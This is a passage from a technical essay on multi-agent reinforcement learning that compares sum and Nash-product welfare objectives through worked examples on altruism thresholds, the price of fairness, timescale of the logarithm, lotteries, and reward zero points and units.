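A group objective that favours mutual cooperation doesn't make it stable. Suppose each player maximises its own payoff plus the altruism weight β times the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth R + βR and defecting is worth T + βS. Cooperating is at least as good when

β ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 6/3 = 2.

Each player would have to care twice as much about the other's payoff as about its own. If the players use logarithms of payoffs instead, the same comparison gives the threshold that Xu and colleagues derive:

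β ≥ log(T/R)/log(R/S) = log 2.5/log 4 ≈ 0.66.

The plain threshold is at most 1 exactly when 2R ≥ T + S, and the logarithmic threshold is at most 1 exactly when R² ≥ TS. These are also the conditions under which the sum and the product, respectively, favour mutual cooperation, because at β = 1 each player maximises the group objective. Xu and colleagues say only that R² ≥ TS "holds for standard payoff matrices", but it follows from their definition of a social dilemma.

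The logarithmic threshold is lower in every game with T > R > S > 0. The logarithm's slope is less than 1/R above R and more than 1/R below it. Taking logarithms therefore shrinks the temptation T − R relative to the harm R − S that defection does to the other player. The two weights are not directly comparable as amounts of altruism, though. At payoffs of (10, 1), a defector with a logarithmic weight of 0.66 values a small gain to its victim about 6.6 times as much as the same gain to itself, because the victim has a tenth as much. (The logarithmic threshold also changes if the designer adds the same constant to every payoff, while the plain one does not.)

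Below these thresholds, there is a range of altruism between mutual defection and mutual cooperation in which one player exploits the other. With plain payoffs, cooperating with a defector becomes worthwhile once S + βT exceeds P + βP, which here means β > 0.125. For β between 0.125 and 2, the only pure-strategy equilibria are the two in which one player defects and the other cooperates. With logarithms, this range runs from about 0.43 to 0.66. Two agents that both fully adopt the sum objective have β = 1, which falls within the plain-payoff range, so each does best for the group by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator.

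### How much total return the product can sacrifice

Whenever the objectives disagree, the product gives up some total return. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness* (2011), measure this loss as a fraction of the highest achievable total:

price of fairness = 1 − (total at the fair choice)/(highest total).

On the shared machine, the product's price is 1 − 2/3, or one third.

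Their main bound for the product has two conditions. The achievable set must be convex (as well as closed and bounded, with no negative returns), and every agent must have the same maximum achievable return. The price is then at most

1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

This gives 8.6% for two agents. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) proves that the exact worst case is slightly lower when n is not a perfect square. For two agents it is (2 − √3)/4, or 6.7%. The table compares the worst cases for the product with those for maximising the minimum, under the same conditions.

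| Agents | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96.1% |

Moulin's radio example, with more stations, shows how the loss can grow so large. Suppose there are nine listeners, one station with three fans and six stations with one fan each. Each listener's maximum is 1, reached when their favourite station plays all the time. The sum is largest when the popular station plays throughout, for a total of 3. The product is largest when that station plays a third of the time and each of the others a ninth. The three fans then get 1/3 each and the other six listeners 1/9 each, for a total of 1.67. This is 44.4% below the maximum total, the largest loss possible for nine agents. With a hundred listeners, the worst case has ten fans of one station and ninety people who each like a different one.

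The difference in total return is smaller with two agents. It is largest when they can split their time between one policy that returns (1, 0.27) and another that returns (0, 1). The sum is highest when they always use the first policy, for a total of 1.27. The product is highest when they use it 68% of the time, which gives returns of about (0.68, 0.5) and a total of 1.18.

These upper bounds don't predict the loss in a typical environment, but the ranking of the two fairness criteria may carry over better. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites a study of the US heart transplant system by Hasankhani and Khademi (2022), in which the price of fairness was lower for the product than for the minimum, as in the table.

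The shared machine's loss is five times the two-agent ceiling because it breaks the second condition. Its achievable set is convex, but agent 1 can get as much as 3 and agent 2 only 1. A designer could make the maxima equal by dividing agent 1's returns by 3. The product's choice would stay at p = 1/2, but the total would then be 1 at every share, so the measured loss would be zero. The bound would hold for the rescaled returns, but it would not measure the loss in the original units. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* accepts such rescaling where utilities only express each party's preferences, but rejects it where they have a common unit, such as money, hours of delay or years of healthy life. If both agents' rewards count items delivered, they also have a common unit.

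The same paper gives the exact worst case for the share of the highest total lost by maximising the product when the agents' maxima are unequal. For maxima of 3 and 1, this worst-case loss is one third, so no convex problem with those maxima has a larger loss than the shared machine. As one agent's maximum grows relative to all the others, the worst-case loss approaches 1 − 1/n. It can't go higher because, by the percentage test, every agent gets at least 1/n of its own maximum under the product. The highest total can't exceed the sum of those maxima, so the total under the product is at least 1/n of the highest total.

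The one-shot dilemma violates the first condition instead. Both players have the same maximum, 10, but without randomisation the achievable set is four separate points. The product favours mutual cooperation over exploitation, which gives up 3 of 11 units of total return, or 27%. In sets like this, the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100%. If the only achievable returns were (100, 0.01), (0.01, 100) and (1.1, 1.1), the product would select the last, with a total of 2.2 instead of 100.01. A shared coin toss between the first two would give each agent an expected return of about 50 and remove the loss.

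## Should the logarithm apply to each step, each episode or the expected return?

The coin toss between (100, 0.01) and (0.01, 100) removes the loss only if the designer averages each agent's return over the toss before multiplying. In any single run, one agent gets 100 and the other 0.01, so the product of their returns is 1, less than the 1.21 from (1.1, 1.1). A designer who multiplies first and then averages would therefore reject the toss. The designer faces a similar choice over time, between multiplying the agents' rewards at every step and multiplying their totals.

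### Three objectives with one name

Let r_i,t be agent i's reward at step t, G_i its return in one run, or episode, and V_i = E[G_i] its expected return. At least three different objectives are called "the product". The table gives their log forms for two agents.

| Objective | Formula | Order of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step log | E[Σ γ^t (log r_1,t + log r_2,t)] | Log, total over time, average over chance |
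| Expected log of returns | E[log G_1 + log G_2] | Total over time, log, average over chance |
| Log of expected returns | log E[G_1] + log E[G_2] | Total over time, average over chance, log |

To scalarise is to turn a list of numbers into one number. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call the three options returns of scalarised rewards (for each step), expected scalarised returns (ESR, for each episode) and scalarised expected returns (SER, for the expected return). They note that the same policy is optimal under all three if the scalarising function is a weighted sum. A designer who uses the sum objective therefore doesn't have to choose, because adding across agents, discounting over time and averaging over chance give the same result in any order.

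A designer who uses the product has to choose whether the logarithm applies to each step, each episode or the expected return, and the name "Nash welfare" doesn't specify which. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* multiplies expected returns, and *FairDICE* adds the logarithms of expected returns. Fan and colleagues compute the welfare of each episode and then average the results. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) defines an "instantaneous" Nash welfare for each round, partly to avoid assignments that would leave a driver stranded without passengers.

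The per-step log and the expected log are both sum objectives. The per-step log replaces each reward with its logarithm, and the expected log replaces each return G_i with log G_i. Only the log of expected returns has no equivalent score for a single run, because it also depends on what would have happened in other runs.

### Taking turns

In the one-shot dilemma with T = 10, R = 4 and S = 1, the product was higher for mutual cooperation than for exploitation. If the same two agents play repeatedly, they can also take turns exploiting each other. Each then gets 10 and 1 in alternate rounds and averages 5.5, as with the shared coin toss, so the product of their averages is again 30.25, compared with 16 for constant cooperation. Taking turns therefore scores higher than constant cooperation under both objectives that total the rewards before taking logarithms.

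The per-step log scores cooperation above turn-taking. Each round of cooperation gives both agents 4 and scores log 16, while each round of turn-taking gives one agent 10 and the other 1 and scores log 10. A learner that maximises the per-step log will therefore cooperate in every round, although taking turns would give each agent an average of 5.5 per round. Taking turns also scores the same as letting agent 1 exploit agent 2 in every round, because the per-step log of a round is the same whichever agent receives the 10.

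In general, turn-taking is better for both agents than cooperation whenever T + S > 2R, but the per-step log still favours cooperation if R² > TS. When both conditions hold, the per-step log therefore selects an outcome that is worse for both agents. This is the same range of R in which the sum and the product disagreed in the one-shot game. Once the agents can take turns, the sum and the product of long-run returns are both higher in this range under turn-taking than under constant cooperation. The sum is 11 per round whichever agent exploits the other, so only the product favours an even split of the turns.

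Discounting slightly favours the agent that exploits first. With γ = 0.9, and with returns multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on a per-round scale, that agent gets 5.74 and the other gets 5.26. Their product, 30.19, is still close to 30.25. The agents could toss a coin for the first turn, or take turns in the order 1, 2, 2, 1, which cuts the difference from 0.47 to 0.05. Constant cooperation has the larger product again only when γ falls below about 0.09, because the first round then makes up most of the return.

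### When a single step is the right unit

With a per-step log, later good steps can't make up for a bad one. That is wrong for agents collecting points towards a total, but it suits some kinds of harm. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car collision. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of each impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash.

Their main example is a month's work schedule for three employees with different skill levels, who handle three tasks of different toxicity. An employee's daily dose is the task's toxicity times one minus the employee's skill, plus noise. The utility function is an S-shaped curve rather than a logarithm, with a threshold of 25 for a daily dose and 400 for a monthly one. A learner trained on monthly totals switched people between tasks and kept everyone's monthly dose near 400, though daily doses sometimes exceeded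 their threshold. A learner trained on daily doses rarely switched people and mostly left them on the tasks that matched their skill.

The daily objective doesn't account for how doses add up over time. The most skilled employee gets an average dose of 17.5 on the most toxic task, which is safely below 25, but thirty days of it come to 525, well above 400.

A third learner, trained on expected monthly totals, rotated two employees and sacrificed the least experienced one. Part of its S-shaped curve is convex, so it can reward giving up on someone who is already far past the threshold. The logarithm penalises that more and more heavily, so this result shouldn't count as evidence against the log of expected returns. The comparison also used a different algorithm for each objective and only three random seeds. It still shows that where the curve is applied can change the learned behaviour, and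 Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer would have to care about daily, monthly and long-run exposure at once.

Applying the logarithm at each step also makes sense if each step affects a different person. Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) note in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* that one line of work applies Nash welfare across rounds for this reason, assuming that the learner meets a new user each time. In their own problem, the same users are present in every round, as when one playlist serves a whole office, and the learner finds out their tastes by asking them to compare pairs of options. Their objective multiplies the users' expected scores under the learner's randomised choice in each round.

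This is a fourth placement, which averages over chance but not over time. In the repeated dilemma, tossing a coin every round would score a product of 30.25 and strict turn-taking only 10, although both give each agent 5.5 per round in the long run.

### Averaging before or after the logarithm

Suppose policy A tosses a coin to decide which agent gets 10 and which gets 2, and policy B gives both agents 5. The table also includes policy C, which always gives 10 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2, and policy D, which tosses one coin to decide whether both agents get 10 or both get 2.

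| Policy | Returns in an episode | Expected sum | Log of expected returns | Expected log of returns | Expected geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2) or (2, 10) | 12 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 4.47 |
| B | (5, 5) | 10 | 3.22 | 3.22 | 5 |
| C | (10, 2) | 12 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 4.47 |
| D | (10, 10) or (2, 2) | 12 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6 |

A scores higher than B on both the sum and the log of expected returns, because A's expected returns are (6, 6). B scores higher on the expected log, because the agents' returns multiply to 25 in every episode of B but only 20 in every episode of A.

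This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. The expected log of returns therefore never exceeds the log of expected returns. For each agent, the gap is

log E[G_i] − E[log G_i].

This gap is again the mean log deviation, but here it measures the variation in one agent's return across episodes rather than the variation between agents. Under A, the gap is 0.294 for each agent, which accounts for the whole difference between 3.58 and 3.00.

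Fan and colleagues use a starker example to justify taking the geometric mean within each episode before averaging over episodes. One policy gives two users returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives both users slightly less than 0.5. The geometric mean of the expected returns is 0.5 for the first policy, so it scores slightly higher than the second, even though one user gets nothing in every episode. The expected geometric mean is zero for the first policy and almost 0.5 for the second. They want to avoid calling a policy fair if it is "unfair in every particular episode" and only evens out over many.

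The expected log does not fully achieve this aim, though. It depends only on the distribution of each agent's own returns, so it gives the same value to A, in which one agent does well when the other does badly, and D, in which they always end up equal. It penalises the risk each agent faces. The expected geometric mean does distinguish A from D, and even ranks D above B.

Fan and colleagues define their objective with the geometric mean and switch to the log form in their experiments, calling the two equivalent. They are equivalent for ranking sure outcomes, which is how their algorithm uses them, but not as objectives to average over chance. (The plain product is different again. Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to it because it isn't concave, and under D the expected product is 52, compared with 36 for the product of the expected returns.)

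The appropriate order depends partly on how often the same agents will face the same policy. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) says that the welfare of expected returns makes sense for a repeated decision but guarantees nothing about any particular run. Mertens and colleagues contrast a company that processes many videos a day, which cares about averages, with a patient who will have a treatment only once.

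The choice between A and B therefore depends on what the designer counts as an episode. Suppose two runs of policy A count as one episode. Half the time, the coin favours each agent once, and their average returns are (6, 6). The expected log rises from 3.00 to 3.29, which beats B's 3.22. As more runs are counted as one episode, the expected log approaches the log of the expected returns.

### Is a fair lottery fair enough?

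Economists debated the same issue long before it arose in multi-agent learning. In 1955, John Harsanyi argued that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, assuming among other things that society's preferences should obey the independence axiom. Roughly, this means that replacing one possible prize in a lottery with an equally good one should leave the lottery as good as before.

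Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to the independence axiom. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, and it is indifferent about who gets it. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide. By the axiom, the toss is no better or worse if the second person's win is replaced with a win for the first. The first person then gets the good either way, so the axiom implies that the toss is no better than simply giving the good to the first person. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a fair chance.

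Diamond's comparison is between A and C in the table. The log of expected returns ranks A higher, as Diamond does, while the sum and the expected log rank the two equally. The expected log penalises imbalance but does not reward a fair procedure. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness before chance has played out are inconsistent with the independence axiom.

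Diamond's example compares the coin toss with an outright gift, and the one from Fan and colleagues compares it with an equal split, so the two are compatible even though they seem to conflict. Someone could reasonably prefer the equal split (B) to the coin toss (A), and the coin toss to the gift (C). Neither log objective alone produces this ranking, but a weighted average of the two does if the weight on the log of expected returns is above zero and below about 38%.

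Practical arguments also support lotteries. Epstein and Segal quote the judge in the trial of a sailor who, in 1841, had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that talents and circumstances are already distributed by a natural lottery, and he asked why an official one should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal answer that a lottery is called for only between options that society ranks equally, and that people may no longer have equal claims after the natural lottery. They think the sum has stranger implications. If organ transplants were free and riskless, the sum would rank leaving a patient with a failed organ equally with forcing a randomly chosen person to swap organs with the patient.

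Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, sides with Harsanyi, rejects Diamond's counterexample and holds that linearity follows from the logic of rational choice under risk.

The expected log is consistent, but it also has a drawback. It ranks B above A, even though B gives each agent an expected return of 5 and A gives each agent 6. If the agents care only about their expected returns, they would both vote for A. If they dislike risk in the way the logarithm describes, they would both vote for B, but then the designer is just adding up their utilities. The log of expected returns always ranks an option higher if it gives every agent a higher expected return, but it violates independence. The sum has neither problem, which is Harsanyi's main argument for it.

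### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the government in Diamond's example tosses the coin and the first person wins. If it evaluates its options afresh by expected returns, it will prefer another toss to handing over the good, for the same reason it preferred the first toss, and it could go on tossing forever.

Epstein and Segal give a less extreme case in which the group objective is the product of two people's expected utilities. There is one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. The winner gets 12 and the loser gets 2, so each person's expected utility is 7 and the product is 49.

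Once the coin has landed, the realised product under this plan is 12 × 2 = 24. Giving all the money to the loser would raise it to 10 × 3 = 30, so a planner who applies the product again will abandon the original plan for a fairer split. If both people foresee this, each expects only 6.5, less than under the original plan, and the product of their expectations falls to 42.25.

Epstein and Segal's remedy is to count what each person would have got had the coin landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. Adding these amounts to each person's utility before multiplying gives 14 × 14 = 196 for the original plan and 12 × 15 = 180 for the revision, so the planner sticks to the plan. The loser gets less weight than under the plain product because they have already had a fair chance.

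A learning system avoids this problem if it trains one joint policy on expected returns from the starting state and then follows it unchanged. But a system that replans at every state would switch to (5, 5) after policy A's coin had landed, if it still could, because 25 is more than 20. It would then have given up expected returns of 6 for a sure 5. The expected log avoids such reversals because its ranking of what to do next doesn't depend on how the coin might otherwise have landed.

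### Remembering who is ahead

The expected log also complicates the choice of action, because the best action can depend on how much reward each agent has already accumulated. Peng and colleagues consider a choice between future rewards of (1, 1) and (10, 0). If neither agent has accumulated anything, (1, 1) is better because its product is 1 rather than 0. If the agents have already accumulated (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so (10, 0) is better. The sum is higher for (10, 0) in both cases, because past rewards add the same amount to either total.

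The same reasoning applies at every step. Let R be the list of rewards accumulated so far, t the number of steps left and W the welfare function. Without discounting, the best achievable expected welfare from state s is

V*(s, R, t) = max over actions a of E[V*(s′, R + r, t − 1)],

where s′ is the next state, r is the list of rewards from action a, and V*(s, R, 0) = W(R). If W is the sum, V*(s, R, t) equals the total of R plus a term that depends only on s and t, so R has no effect on which action is best. A policy for the sum may need to know how much time is left, but it never needs to know who is ahead. With the logarithm or the geometric mean, R stays inside the function, and the policy has to keep track of it.

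An example from Fan and colleagues shows how much this memory can help. One of n users, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then reaches the same state whichever user was rewarded, and picks one user to leave out while every other user gets 1. The rewards sum to n whatever the agent does. An agent that remembers who was rewarded first can leave that user out, so everyone finishes with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. An agent that looks only at the current state leaves out the right user with probability 1/n, and otherwise someone finishes with 0, so its expected geometric mean is 1/n.

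Maximising the log of expected returns requires no memory here. If the agent leaves out a user at random, each user expects 1/n from the first stage and (n − 1)/n from the second, for a total of 1. This holds more generally, because expected returns depend on a policy only through how often it leads to each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. A randomised rule based only on the current state can match the frequencies of any policy. Mertens and colleagues add accumulated rewards to the state for both objectives, but for the log of expected returns this can help only if the agents cannot randomise jointly.

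In the repeated dilemma, a fresh shared coin toss in each round gives both agents an expected 5.5 per round without memory, and this maximizes the log of expected returns. Taking strict turns gives a higher expected log, but the agents have to remember who went last. Over two rounds, independent tosses let the same agent exploit the other twice half the time, so the expected sum of the logs of the two agents' average payoffs is 2.86, compared with 3.41 when each takes one turn.

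## How do units, zero points and negative returns affect the product?

A designer who sets each agent's rewards has to choose a unit, such as one point per item delivered, and a level that counts as zero. The units don't affect which joint policy the product objective selects, wherever the logarithm is applied, but the zero level can change the selection completely. Under the sum objective, the units can change the selection and the zero level has no effect.

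### Changing the units

Multiplying agent 2's rewards by a positive constant k multiplies both V_2 and the product by k under every joint policy, so the same policy still has the largest product. The sum becomes V_1 + kV_2, which changes how much agent 2 counts.

On the shared machine, where p is agent 1's share of the time slots, quadrupling agent 2's rewards changes the returns from (3p, 1 − p) to (3p, 4 − 4p). The sum changes from 1 + 2p to 4 − p, so maximizing it now gives every slot to agent 2 instead of agent 1. The product becomes 12p(1 − p), which is still largest at p = 1/2.

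Whether this stability is desirable depends on why the numbers quadrupled. Suppose agent 2's rewards used to count crates and now count the four boxes in each crate. The work is the same, so there is no reason to reassign the machine. Fan and colleagues see a practical benefit in not having to tune the relative scales of the rewards when using the product. There is also a theoretical reason to want this stability, because economists often infer utilities from people's choices among lotteries, and those choices don't determine the unit or the zero of each person's utility. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes that a solution must be invariant to changes in both to avoid depending on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

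Now suppose that agent 2 has become four times as productive and both agents' rewards still count crates. The product still gives agent 2 half of the time, although every extra slot for agent 2 would now raise output. *Rational Bargaining* defends the sum for cases where the scale carries information, such as when utility represents willingness to pay and the sum equals economic surplus. A designer who uses the product can give agent 2 more weight only through an exponent. Maximising V_1 × V_2², for example, gives agent 2 two thirds of the slots.

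Agents, or their owners, may also have a reason to exaggerate the scale of the utilities they report. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) observes that under the sum, an agent who reports the highest utility for every item gets every item. The usual fix is to rescale each agent's utilities to a common total before adding them. In principle, the product doesn't need this fix because its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on each agent's scale. However, *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) warns that a procedure can lose this invariance by using the raw size of the agents' reports, and gives a two-agent example of how this can be exploited.

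### Moving the zero

Adding a constant c to both agents' returns on the shared machine changes the product to (3p + c)(1 − p + c). Its slope in p is 3 + 2c − 6p, so it is largest at

p = 1/2 + c/3,

or at p = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows what this does to the agents' original returns, before the constant.

| Constant added | Agent 1's share of slots | Original returns | Total |
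|---|---|---|---|
| Just above −0.75 | About 1/4 | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1/2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | (2, 0.33) | 2.33 |
| 1 | 5/6 | (2.5, 0.17) | 2.67 |
| 1.5 or more | 1 | (3, 0) | 3 |

At c = 1.5, maximising the product gives the same choice as maximising the sum. Subtracting a constant instead moves the choice towards the equal returns that maximise the minimum. The constant therefore works much like α in the α-fair family, but a designer can change it unintentionally.

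The reason is that for large c

log(c + V) = log c + log(1 + V/c) ≈ log c + V/c.

Adding this up over n agents gives n log c + (V_1 + … + V_n)/c. The first term is the same for every policy, so the sum of returns in the second term determines the ranking. The next term in the approximation, −V²/(2c²), matters only when the sums are almost equal, and then it favours the more equal returns. For the returns (9, 1) and (4, 4), the product is larger for (9, 1) only when c exceeds 3.5.

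Programmers often add a constant inside a logarithm so that the code doesn't fail when a return is zero. Choosing that constant is also a choice about fairness, and its effect depends on its size relative to the returns. If the machine's returns were discounted totals with γ = 0.99, they would be 100 times as large, and adding 1.5 to them would raise agent 1's share only from 50% to 50.5%. Adding 1.5 to every reward instead would add 150 to each total and give agent 1 the whole machine.

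Adding the same constant c to every agent's return also makes the allocation that maximizes the product depend on the units of reward. With c = 1.5, quadrupling agent 2's rewards cuts agent 1's share of the slots from 100% to about 44%.

*Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) distinguishes changes to one agent's utility from equal changes to every agent's utility. The table shows whether each kind of change can alter the selected policy.

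| Change to the returns | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one agent's returns by a positive constant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multiply all returns by the same positive constant | No | No | No |
| Add a constant to one agent's returns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add the same constant to all returns | No | Yes | No |

Exaggerating its returns by a constant factor can help an agent under the sum but not under the product, where it can gain instead by understating its returns by a constant amount. For example, if agent 2 understates its return by 0.2 at every share, the product becomes 3p(0.8 − p), and maximizing it gives agent 2 60% of the slots instead of 50%.

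Sometimes the zero point can't be determined from the data. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) study how to learn several parties' rewards from their choices between pairs of options, as developers do when they train language models on human feedback. In their model, the probability that a party prefers one option depends only on the difference between its rewards for the two, so any constant added to both cancels out. They choose a constant large enough to keep every return positive, and note that a different constant may change the best policy.

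In a variant of their opening example, one party values options A, B and C at 1, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 1. If the learner must pick a single option without randomising, the product selects the compromise, B, when the constant added to both parties' values is below 0.8, and A or C when it is above. The parties' predicted choices are the same in both cases, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal which case holds. Comparisons carry some information about scale, because people choose more consistently when the difference in reward is larger. They therefore suit the sum better than the product, since the constant doesn't affect which option the sum selects.

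### What should count as zero?

Nash avoided the problem of arbitrary constants by multiplying the agents' gains over a reference outcome. If d_i is agent i's return in that outcome, adding a constant to the agent's returns changes V_i and d_i equally, so the gain V_i − d_i stays the same. The designer has to choose the reference outcome instead of a constant.

Kaneko and Nakamura measured from an origin that is the worst outcome for everyone. On the shared machine this could be leaving it idle, which gives (0, 0) and the familiar equal split of the slots. Nash measured from what each party would get without an agreement. Suppose that without one, both agents grab at the machine in every slot. Agent 1 is faster and gets 50% of the slots, agent 2 gets 10%, and the other 40% go to waste. The returns without agreement are then (1.5, 0.1), and the product of the gains is

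(3p − 1.5)(1 − p − 0.1),

which is largest at p = 0.7. Each agent keeps the slots it would have won anyway, and they divide the wasted 40% equally.

| Zero point | Agent 1's share of slots | Returns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle machine (0, 0) | 50% | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| No agreement (1.5, 0.1) | 70% | (2.1, 0.3) | 2.4 |

In general, p = 1/2 + d_1/6 − d_2/2 when that leaves both agents with a gain. Agent 1 can get more of the machine by doing better in the scramble or by making agent 2 do worse. Rewarding this is reasonable if the agents have separate owners who could refuse to take part, because it guarantees that nobody loses by joining. A designer who controls all the agents has less reason to favor the one that does better in the scramble.

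An obvious way to estimate learning agents' outcome without agreement is to train each one independently on its own reward and record its return. The result can vary from run to run, so the random seed can affect which split counts as fair under the product. If another run of independent training gave each agent 30% of the slots, with returns of (0.9, 0.3), the product would again be maximized by an equal split.

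Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, illustrates the same difficulty with two roommates who must agree on house rules. If they fail to agree, they still have to live together, so they will end up in some equilibrium, but nothing determines which one. For two players and a convex achievable set, Vartiainen's solution picks the outcome and the reference point together, as the pair that maximises the product of the differences between them. If the agents may leave the shared machine idle, this selects the idle machine as the reference point and the equal split as the outcome. The method needs no outside information about the zero point, but it doesn't show that the agents would end up at the reference point if they didn't cooperate.

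A zero point can also be too high. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* measures gains from each agent's average outcome over the available options. If the options are to give the whole machine to agent 1 or to agent 2, that average is (1.5, 0.5), which is on the Pareto frontier. No share then gives both agents a gain, so there is no pair of positive gains to multiply.

### When a return is zero

If any agent's return is zero, the product is zero, whatever the other agents receive. The returns (0, 1000, 1000) therefore have the same product as (0, 0, 0) and a lower product than (0.01, 0.01, 0.01). While one return remains zero, improving the other agents' returns does not increase the product, although most designers would want a group objective to reflect such improvements at the very least.

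If one agent gets zero under every policy, for instance because it can't reach any of the items, the product is always zero and every policy ties. Mandal and Gan (2023) mention this case in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, for a learner that serves several agents and has rewards between 0 and 1. The learner can randomise over policies, so if each agent had some policy that gave it a positive return, mixing those policies would give every agent one. So if every policy ties at zero, some agent can never get anything. Leaving that agent out of the product doesn't lower its return, and lets the product rank policies by the other agents' returns.

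The designer has to drop the same agents from the product for every policy. Multiplying only the positive returns of each outcome would score (9, 0.5) at 4.5 and (9, 0) at 9, so the learner would gain by reducing agent 2's return to 0.

Without randomisation, it may be possible to help each agent but not all of them at once, as when three people share two indivisible goods. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) first find a largest set of people who can all have positive utility, then maximise the product within that set. Anyone outside it has zero utility. If several sets are equally large, the tie-break decides who is left out. Because the rule first maximises the number of people with positive utility, it selects (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0) over (100, 100, 0, 0) if those are the only options.

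Caragiannis and colleagues consider such cases highly unlikely in practice. These cases are probably more common in learning, because an untrained agent may earn nothing for many episodes, and its estimated return is then zero even if it could do better.

### Returns close to zero

Returns just above zero cause a milder version of the problem. If one agent has a return of 1 and the other 0.0001, the geometric mean is 0.01, and raising the lower return to 0.0004 doubles it. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) identifies this as an extra difficulty for learning, because the slope of the geometric mean grows without limit as a return approaches zero, so small errors in estimated returns can become large errors in welfare. The plain product has no such steep region when returns lie between 0 and 1.

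*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts an upper bound on the slope by assuming that any agreement beats no agreement by at least a fixed positive amount for every player. The bound is inversely proportional to that amount. The assumption is strong, and it fails in the scramble for the machine, where any share for agent 1 below 50% or above 90% leaves at least one agent worse off than no agreement.

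Designers more often use a floor or an offset. A floor replaces every return below some small ε with ε. It doesn't change the ranking of outcomes above the floor, but it allows a large enough return for one agent to outweigh leaving another with nothing. Between (9, 0) and (0.2, 0.2), the product with a floor selects (0.2, 0.2) if ε is 0.001 and (9, 0) if ε is 0.01. A floor also removes the incentive to make small improvements to an agent's return while it is still below ε, even though that agent needs them most.

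An offset, which adds a constant to every return, preserves that incentive but changes the trade-offs everywhere. In the α-fair framework of Xu and colleagues, the offset ν also limits how much weight an agent can get. With the logarithm, an agent's weight is 1/(ν + V_i), so it can't exceed 1/ν when returns are positive. Their guarantee that each update improves the objective includes a penalty for changing the policy, and one part of that penalty grows with 1/ν². Cutting ν to a tenth makes that part 100 times as large. A smaller offset therefore keeps the objective closer to the true product, but the guarantee then covers only smaller policy changes.

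### Negative returns

With two agents, the returns (−2, −3) have a product of 6, higher than the 4 from (1, 4). Making both agents worse off, by moving from (−2, −3) to (−3, −4), raises the product to 12. If only one return is negative, helping the other agent lowers the product, from −5 at (5, −1) to −10 at (10, −1). With the log form, the failure is at least easy to notice, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

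Negative rewards are common in reinforcement learning, where designers often penalize agents for time, fuel use or collisions. Xu and colleagues assume positive rewards in their α-fair framework and acknowledge that this limits the environments it can be used in. Their neural networks also end in a function that outputs only positive values. This keeps the logarithm of the estimated returns defined, but the estimates would be wrong if the true returns were negative.

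The simplest way to handle negative returns is to add a constant large enough to make every possible return positive, but this can make the product behave almost like the sum. Suppose each agent can lose up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, so that the worst possible return is −100, and the designer adds slightly more than 100. If the realistic choices are (−1, −9) and (−6, −6), they become about (99, 91) and (94, 94), and the product is higher for the unequal pair. Measured from −10, the same choices are (9, 1) and (4, 4), and the product is higher for the equal pair. The worst possible return is therefore a poor zero point for a designer who cares about imbalance if no sensible policy comes near it.

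In their work on altruism, Xu and colleagues define a shift that subtracts the lowest payoff any player can get. This removes negative numbers but turns the lowest payoff into zero, where the logarithm is still undefined. In the one-shot dilemma, the lowest payoff is 1, so the shift leaves an exploited cooperator with 0. Any altruism weight above zero then makes defecting against a cooperator infinitely bad, so mutual cooperation is stable with almost no altruism. Without the shift, which Xu and colleagues omit when they derive their threshold, the threshold is about 0.66. Adding 10 to every payoff would raise it to about 1.48, and larger constants would bring it close to 2, the threshold for plain payoffs.

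## What are the arguments for adding and for multiplying?

Economists have mostly argued for one objective or the other by stating general requirements, called axioms, and proving which rankings of outcomes satisfy all of them. Such proofs exist for both the sum and the product. The proofs share most of their axioms, so the choice between the objectives depends on the few axioms that differ.

### How far the shared requirements go

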